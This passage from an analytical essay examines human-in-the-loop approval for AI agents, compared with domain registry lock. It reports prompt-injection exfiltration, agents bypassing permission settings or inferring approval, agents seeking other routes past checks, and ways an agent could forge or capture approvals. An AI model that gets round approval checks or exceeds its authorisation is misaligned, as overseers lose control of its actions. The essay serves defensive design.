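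Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* claims that even a compromised agent cannot carry out sensitive actions without explicit approval. This is true if the service refuses every request that lacks an approved token. In the article's sample code, the agent's own software checks for approval before running a stock-trading tool, and it also writes the message requesting that approval. An agent that could reach the trading service another way would not have to request approval.

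A partnership between Auth0, IBM and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, may offer a stronger confirmation. In a co-written post, IBM's Naveen Kaul promises "cryptographically verified human approval" for high-stakes actions. A physical key is hard for an agent to use, but it prevents substitution only if its signature covers the details of the action and not just the person's login.

### What AWS and Cloudflare document

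AWS has a check in the service itself, called Multi-party approval. AWS (2025) launched it for a type of backup vault that keeps copies of a customer's data isolated. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a requester starts the approval process by attempting a protected operation. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* gives the example of an operation that opens access to a protected vault so that the customer can restore its data.

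The rules in AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* are close to the design for example.com. An operation stays pending until enough members of a team approve it, such as two out of three. The request expires after 24 hours, and silence counts as a rejection. Once the team approves, AWS carries out the operation automatically with the requester's permissions. Administrators need the team's approval to change the team or the number of votes required.

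In the first version, however, a company's login administrators could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's place. In February 2026, eight months after the launch, AWS (2026) announced that approvers would also have to enter a six-digit code sent by email, within ten minutes and three attempts. An agent with a login administrator's credential could have done the same. The emailed code prevents this only if the agent cannot read or redirect the approver's email.

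The main limit of Multi-party approval is that it covers only operations AWS has chosen, and customers cannot add their own. In May 2026, AWS extended it to the root certificates that its payment cryptography service trusts (AWS, 2026).

For everything else, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells customers how to build a check. The workflow pauses and sends a resume token to a separate approval application, which shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token with the answer. The reviewer never handles the credentials. The agent must not have them either, because it could approve its own request if it could read and return the token. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends blocking the action in most cases.

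AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, which can help them notice mistakes. But an agent that has accepted a false security finding will give that finding as its reason, so reviewers also need a description that the agent did not write.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers three ways to involve a person. A developer can pause a whole task, for months if necessary, until someone approves it. A developer can also mark individual tools as needing approval. When the model's code calls such a tool, Cloudflare's software records the call and its exact arguments, stops, and makes the recorded call only after approval, so the approval applies to one specific action. In the third method, the outside service asks the agent's software to show the user a form or a link. By linking to its own page, the service can control the approval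 step, as Namecheap does with its payment page.

In Cloudflare's sample code for the first two methods, the function that approves an action is part of the agent's own software. In the sample for pausing a whole task, that function accepts any approver name the caller supplies, and the accompanying web page always supplies "admin". The sample creates an ordinary table in the agent's database for the approval log, although Cloudflare describes the log for such tasks as immutable. Developers would presumably add proper logins before using the code, and the model can't approve its own request unless a developer gives it a way to reach the approval function. This may be enough protection against a model's mistakes, but it would not stop an agent that had found a token for the outside service.

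### Choosing which actions need approval

Asking a person to approve every action would be slow and expensive. A company can decide when to ask by comparing the loss it expects to avoid with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that a request is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the approver catches it, and *c* the cost of asking.

Without approval, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With approval, only the requests that the approver misses cause a loss, so the expected total is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*. Asking is cheaper when:

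*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose 1 in 2,000 requests to change name servers is wrong, a wrong change costs the company $2,000,000, and the approver catches 60% of wrong requests. Requiring approval then saves an average of 1/2,000 × $2,000,000 × 0.6 = $600 per request. If approval costs $50 in staff time and delay, the company should require it. For a routine edit, such as a new address for an internal test server, a mistake might cost $500. With the same error and detection rates, approval would save an average of 15 cents, so the company should let the agent go ahead without it.

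These values are only illustrative, and nobody has good figures for *p* or *d*, but the decision about name servers does not depend on precise ones. With the other values unchanged, asking is worth its cost if the approver catches more than 1 in 20 bad requests, or if more than 1 in 24,000 requests is wrong. Asking is clearly not worthwhile for the routine edit, since even a perfect approver would save only 25 cents. The difficult cases fall between these two, near the break-even loss, which is about $167,000 at these values of *p* and *d*.

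*p* depends on both the type of action and what the agent has been doing. An agent that has just read a log full of outsiders' text is more likely to make a bad request. If *p* rises to 1 in 50, the break-even loss falls to about $4,200. AWS suggests considering such signals, including the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. It also warns against leaving the classification to a language model that has read the same untrusted text, because an attacker could use that text to make the model classify the action as low-risk. The final decision should follow fixed rules that run where the agent cannot edit them.

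*L* should reflect the worst thing the action makes possible. For adding a DNS record that could get an attacker a TLS certificate, *L* may be close to the figure for changing name servers, even though the edit looks routine. Splitting a task into small actions can also hide a large loss. Asking about each of 1,000 edits at 15 cents would be wasteful, but one question about the whole batch could save up to $150. The approver would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a list that long, but the question would still be worth $50 if they caught more than 20%.

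AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions in a similar way, into three levels but without numbers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells its operator about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS's other guide is stricter and calls for one reviewer even for low-risk changes. At 15 cents a time, the rule favours the more relaxed version. Both seem too permissive if they let an agent read anything, since PocketOS's agent got its token by reading a file.

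AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent may then repeat it. This lowers *c* for routine work. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command or resource, and excluding higher-risk actions or asking again at set intervals. Approval to edit one test server's address fits that advice, but approval to edit any record for example.com would let a manipulated agent redirect the company's mail without asking anyone.

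The rule also has weaknesses. It treats a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $2,000,000 the same as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small company might not survive the larger loss and should ask for approval more often than the rule suggests. Too many prompts can also lower *d*, because approvers stop reading them.

If a DNS provider fails and the company loses $10,000 an hour, waiting half an hour for approval costs $5,000, far more than the $600 that asking would save, so the rule would let the agent switch name servers without approval. An attacker who knew this could fake an outage or wait for a real one, so *p* is probably higher at such times too. The company could instead approve specific backup name servers in advance and let the agent switch only to those.

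## Whether the case for registry lock carries over to agents

Registries designed their locks for valuable names whose settings rarely change. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions a day across many services, so a defence that suits domains may not suit agents. The case for using it anyway rests on five premises:

1. The dangerous actions are few, and someone can list them in advance.
2. A system outside the agent's control can refuse them.
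3. The agent can neither use nor alter the channel that carries the approval.
4. The approver can tell a right request from a wrong one.
5. The organisation can afford the delay.

All five conditions have to hold for the same action. If one fails, nobody asks for approval, the service doesn't wait for it, the agent supplies it, the approver gives it without thinking, or the company turns off the check to save time.

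The premises mostly hold for a locked .com name. Verisign has to block three kinds of request, and it does so in its own database. An intruder who has broken into the registrar's software normally can't answer an employee's phone. Few companies change name servers often enough for the delay to matter. The premise about the approver's judgement is the weakest, because Verisign calls the registrar rather than the registrant.

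### Listing the dangerous actions

Usage data suggest that the list could be short. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and had its model Claude assess each one. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools by how well someone could recover from their use. It put 62.1% in the safest of five classes, which includes tools that only read data, and 21.5% in the least recoverable. The results probably differ so much because the first study counted calls and the second counted available tools, and agents seldom use the hard-to-reverse tools they have.

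Drawing up the list takes judgement, though. Sufi later rated 148 of the same tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 tools and were more pessimistic for 67 of the other 73.

A deeper problem is that harm can come from a series of steps that are all permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. A list of forbidden actions would not catch the request, because the user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

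Harm of this kind occurred at an average rate of 21.0% on *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.7% to 37.6%. It is probably much less common in ordinary office work than on a benchmark for unsafe behaviour. But Anthropic's 0.8% isn't conclusive, because Claude judged each call in isolation. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved that some violations appear only when someone compares separate runs of an agent, so a check limited to one run at a time cannot catch them without also raising false alarms.

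The list still works where a long series of steps has to end in one recognisable act. An agent might read fifty files before it redirects example.com at the registry, but the redirection needs an update to the delegation, which the registry can hold whatever came before it. Deleting a database and its backups is similar, and so is paying a new supplier. But an agent could leak a confidential plan gradually through twenty harmless-looking messages, and there would be no single message to lock. DNS records at a hosting provider fall in between, since most edits are routine but one can be enough to get a hijacker a certificate.

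The invoice case also ends in a recognisable action, an email to someone outside the company, but the approver needs to know where the attachment came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make each new file. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its running record of those steps.

### A system that can refuse

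Many services have no way to hold a dangerous command for approval, as PocketOS found with Railway. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which either the model's training or improvised checks in the application determine whether the agent makes a call. Neither is out of the agent's reach the way a registry's database is out of a registrar's.

A product's permission settings may cover only one route to a service. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that its permission settings covered. In agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser, the researchers found no permission settings, and ChatGPT reached Gmail through the browser without asking. These products change quickly, so the gap may have closed, but a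 company would have to test again after each update.

The lack of such checks reflects what vendors have chosen to build, and vendors can add them, as many registries did with locks and AWS did with Multi-party approval. Researchers have also published many designs. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforce at least some rules without relying on an AI's judgement.

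Until a service offers its own hold, a company can rely on a gateway if the agent cannot find a credential that bypasses it. The company can check this by sending a forbidden command to a test account with each credential the agent could plausibly find. If the service carries out the command with any of them, the gateway does not work as a lock, regardless of the agent's instructions.

The history of registry lock suggests that adoption may be slow for agents too. Registrars had little reason to promote locks, and few registrants bought them. Agent vendors compete partly on how seldom their products interrupt the user, so they may be no more eager to promote out-of-band verification.

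### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

A domain thief has to break into the approver's mailbox, but an agent may already have access because its owner wanted help with email. Some agents can also make phone calls or use a browser where the approver is logged in. In the earlier two-channel calculation, the chance that such an agent controls the second channel, given that it controls the first, is close to 1.

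Software can also answer on the approver's behalf. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and asked for a task that involved an email draft. Claude created the draft without asking them, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft email is harmless, and the inference was arguably right, but a person who chooses "Needs approval" expects to give that approval themselves. The only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely.

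An approver who gets eighty requests a day may even deliberately hand the routine ones to an AI assistant. If that assistant runs on the same model as the agent making the requests, it may make the same mistakes, and a planted instruction that works on one could also work on the other.

A written rule against touching the approval channel is not enough, because agents sometimes look for another way forward when a check stops them, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges. The approver's separate signing device is a better safeguard, provided it works only when a person touches it, because an agent misled by text planted in a log still can't touch the device. The device should belong to someone other than the agent's user where possible, and nobody should connect it to a computer that the agent operates.

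A telephone call protects less well against agents than it did against domain thieves, because a machine can now hold a conversation. Verisign's security phrase still helps, provided nobody has saved it in a document the agent can read.

These measures prevent an agent from giving the approval, but an agent can still influence it. An approver can paste the request into a chatbot, ask whether it looks all right, and then touch the key to approve it. The service receives the same valid approval whether the approver or the chatbot made the decision. The company therefore relies on the approver's habits, about which there is now a good deal of evidence.

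### How well people review requests

People who use coding agents approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic at first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of them. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 request in 2,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of them. Anthropic contrasts users' 3% rejection rate for permission prompts with their 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

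Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

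The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions with watching them. Watching suits work that someone can correct afterwards, but it would not have saved a database that an agent deleted in nine seconds. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer screen, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed some of the actions. Oversight still helped, mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

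Surveys suggest that careful professionals are not much better at reviewing agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone probably doesn't explain it. On this evidence, warning approvers about disasters is unlikely to be enough. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line did look more closely at several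 kinds of sensitive action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners scrutinized a request depended on trust, time pressure and the likely consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only mean the user is tired of being asked.

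Poor approval prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means agreeing to everything in that script.

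Three controlled studies measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

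Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of participants had to approve every action.

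Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Some saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. Others saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence on its combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
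| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Reviewers did worst in the studies where bad requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Bad requests would be rarer in real use than in any of these experiments.

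Each result has limitations. Anthropic published its study while promoting an automatic alternative, and its testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were close to helpful, and 30 of the 34 people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

A better prompt clearly helps, mostly by supplying the facts. Volunteers who saw the restriction and a plain chronological log refused 67.5% of bad requests. The further gain from stating the consequence was uncertain, and it disappeared for violations that ran through several intermediate steps. The fuller prompts also made people slightly less likely to approve good requests. They approved 85.8% with the consequence prompt, compared with 91.7% with the ordinary one.

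In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach, after statistical adjustment, than people who had to approve each action by hand. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. The group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, its members approved 133 out of 199. If a company never wants an agent to do something, it should forbid that action outright rather than rely on someone to say no each time.

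None of these experiments reproduces the situation of a registry lock approver, a named person who gets a few requests a year about a domain their organisation owns. The approver needs to know whether the organisation asked for the change, which they can find out from the work order or a colleague, and doesn't need to judge whether ns2.example.com is a well-configured server. Choosing an approver who knows about planned changes therefore makes up for much of the lack of technical expertise, but it doesn't help with a shell command whose effects only a specialist could predict.

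The results suggest that approval may stop being worthwhile after about fifty prompts. Under the earlier rule for choosing actions, requiring approval for a name server change was worth its $50 cost if the approver caught more than 5% of bad requests. The testers caught 13.6% overall, and at that rate approval would save $136 per request. After fifty prompts they caught only 5%, so approval would save $50 and the company would just break even.

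### Four hours or twelve minutes

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that take 400 actions a day each, or 8,000 in total, and a proper review takes three minutes.

| Share of actions that need approval | Requests a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,000 | 400 hours |
| 1% | 80 | 4 hours |
| 0.05% | 4 | 12 minutes |

Reviewing every action would take fifty people working eight-hour days, and AWS warns that it would also produce rubber-stamp approvals. If 1% of actions needed review, one person could handle them in half a working day, but would pass fifty prompts, the point at which Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. If only 0.05% needed review, the approver would have time to look up each work order.

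Three minutes per request is longer than volunteers took in Hossain and colleagues' study, where the median was 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with the chronological log. At 39 seconds each, eighty requests would take only 52 minutes. But those volunteers still approved about a third of the bad requests, and they did not have to find a work order or call a colleague.

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, this company would have 64 requests a day to review, which would take more than three hours. "Irreversible" is too broad a test for an approval list, since it includes every email to a customer. The company would have to require approval only for actions that are irreversible and high-consequence to get down to four requests a day.

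Having very few requests creates a different problem, because an approver who rarely sees a bad one may stop looking for them. If 1 in 2,000 requests is wrong, an approver who sees four a day will meet a bad one about every 500 days. A company could keep the approver alert by occasionally sending a fake request that they should refuse. These tests would also show how many bad requests the approver catches. No one has that figure now, and the rule for choosing actions depends on it more than on any other.

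Verification takes a person's time and also makes the agent wait. Companies use agents largely for speed, and Anthropic reports that business customers using its automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. More enthusiastic users may have adopted the mode first, so skipping prompts may not account for all of that gain. Some companies also leave agents running overnight, when a request made at 2 a.m. could hold up the work until morning.

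If the approver takes half an hour to answer and the agent can do nothing else meanwhile, eighty requests a day would take up 40 agent-hours, or two hours for each of the 20 agents. Four requests would take up two agent-hours altogether. The delay is therefore acceptable only if the list of actions that need approval is short. Most agents could work on another task while they waited, and people usually plan a name server change days ahead. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer, which limits the wait.

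### Rival approaches

Critics of human approval can accept most of this evidence and still conclude that a company should depend on people as little as possible. They have four main alternatives, none of which requires all of the premises.

| Approach | What it avoids | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | A protected approval channel, an alert approver, delay | A list of dangerous permissions; a service that enforces the limits |
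| Reversible operations | The same, for any action that someone can undo | A list of what nobody can undo; saved copies the agent can't delete |
| Automated policy checks | The same, for any case the rules can decide | A more detailed list, written as rules; a place to enforce them |
| Review by another model | A human approver and their channel, most of the delay, an exact list | A place to enforce the decision; a model that can tell right requests from wrong ones |

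Narrower credentials limit the harm an agent can do, because it can't misuse a power it doesn't have, whether it errs or someone manipulates it. This protection doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and it doesn't delay the agent's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets a sensible test for agents that delegate work to other agents. A reviewer should be able to read exactly what authority the second agent has, and that authority should be narrower than the first agent's. A token that could only add and remove domain names would have kept PocketOS's database safe.

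Removing permissions should usually come first, because each one a company removes shortens the list of actions that need approval. But this can't help when the dangerous action is part of the agent's job. An agent that manages a company's name servers, for example, needs a credential that lets it request changes to them. The same paper also notes that most deployments have no demonstrable limit on what an agent could disclose by combining two permitted tools.

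Permissions can also be hard to remove later. Michael and Roesner found that once a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had access to a folder, the user could not withdraw that access within the app.

**Reversible operations.** *Parallax* (2026) proposes that, before any destructive action, a system save enough information to restore the previous state. This works even if every earlier check has failed and nobody recognised the bad request in advance, as long as someone notices the damage while the saved copy still exists. Railway's new delay on deletions applies the same idea, and Crane could have used it to restore the database immediately.

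Undoing an action can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an agent's saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. Their safer method merged the two versions and stopped when the edits overlapped.

Some actions cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi state that a backup cannot reverse disclosure, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. A domain hijack is one such action, because restoring the name servers does not make stolen passwords secret again. People who favour reversibility therefore still want human approval for the actions that registry lock was built to stop.

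**Automated policy checks.** A fixed rule applies in the same way to the eight-thousandth request of the day as to the first, and flattery or pressure doesn't change the result. *Before the Tool Call* argues for such a check before every action, on the grounds that the gap between what agents can do and what they should do is a problem of authorisation. These checks can work well. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds.

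Enforcement by rule shifts the work to whoever writes the rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which tests this kind of enforcement, found single calls fairly easy to check and combinations of calls much harder, and it acknowledges that the protection is only as good as the policy. General rules also lack some of the facts needed. For example, ns2.example.com and ns2.example.net are both valid name servers, and no general rule specifies which one the registrant wanted. The company could add a list of permitted servers, but someone would then have to approve additions, and an attacker would try to get a name added. For rare changes, approving those additions amounts to out-of-band approval at an earlier stage.

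Anthropic makes the strongest case for replacing the human reviewer with a second model. Its automatic mode sends an agent's riskier actions to a classifier, which decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or any outside text the agent has read. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted instructions can influence the classifier to allow a bad command. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

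In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did as well late in a session as early on. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. A model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. In a separate test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to manipulate three Claude models in automatic mode succeeded.

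Having a person review the commands the classifier lets through helps only if that person pays attention. The testers would have added almost nothing, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

The classifier can also misjudge what the user has authorised. An earlier version missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not clearly authorise overwriting a project's history. The classifier has to infer from a conversation what the responsible person wanted, whereas an approver can be asked directly. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

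The classifier also works only inside Anthropic's own products, so, unlike a registry lock, it cannot stop an intruder who uses a stolen registrar credential from another computer.
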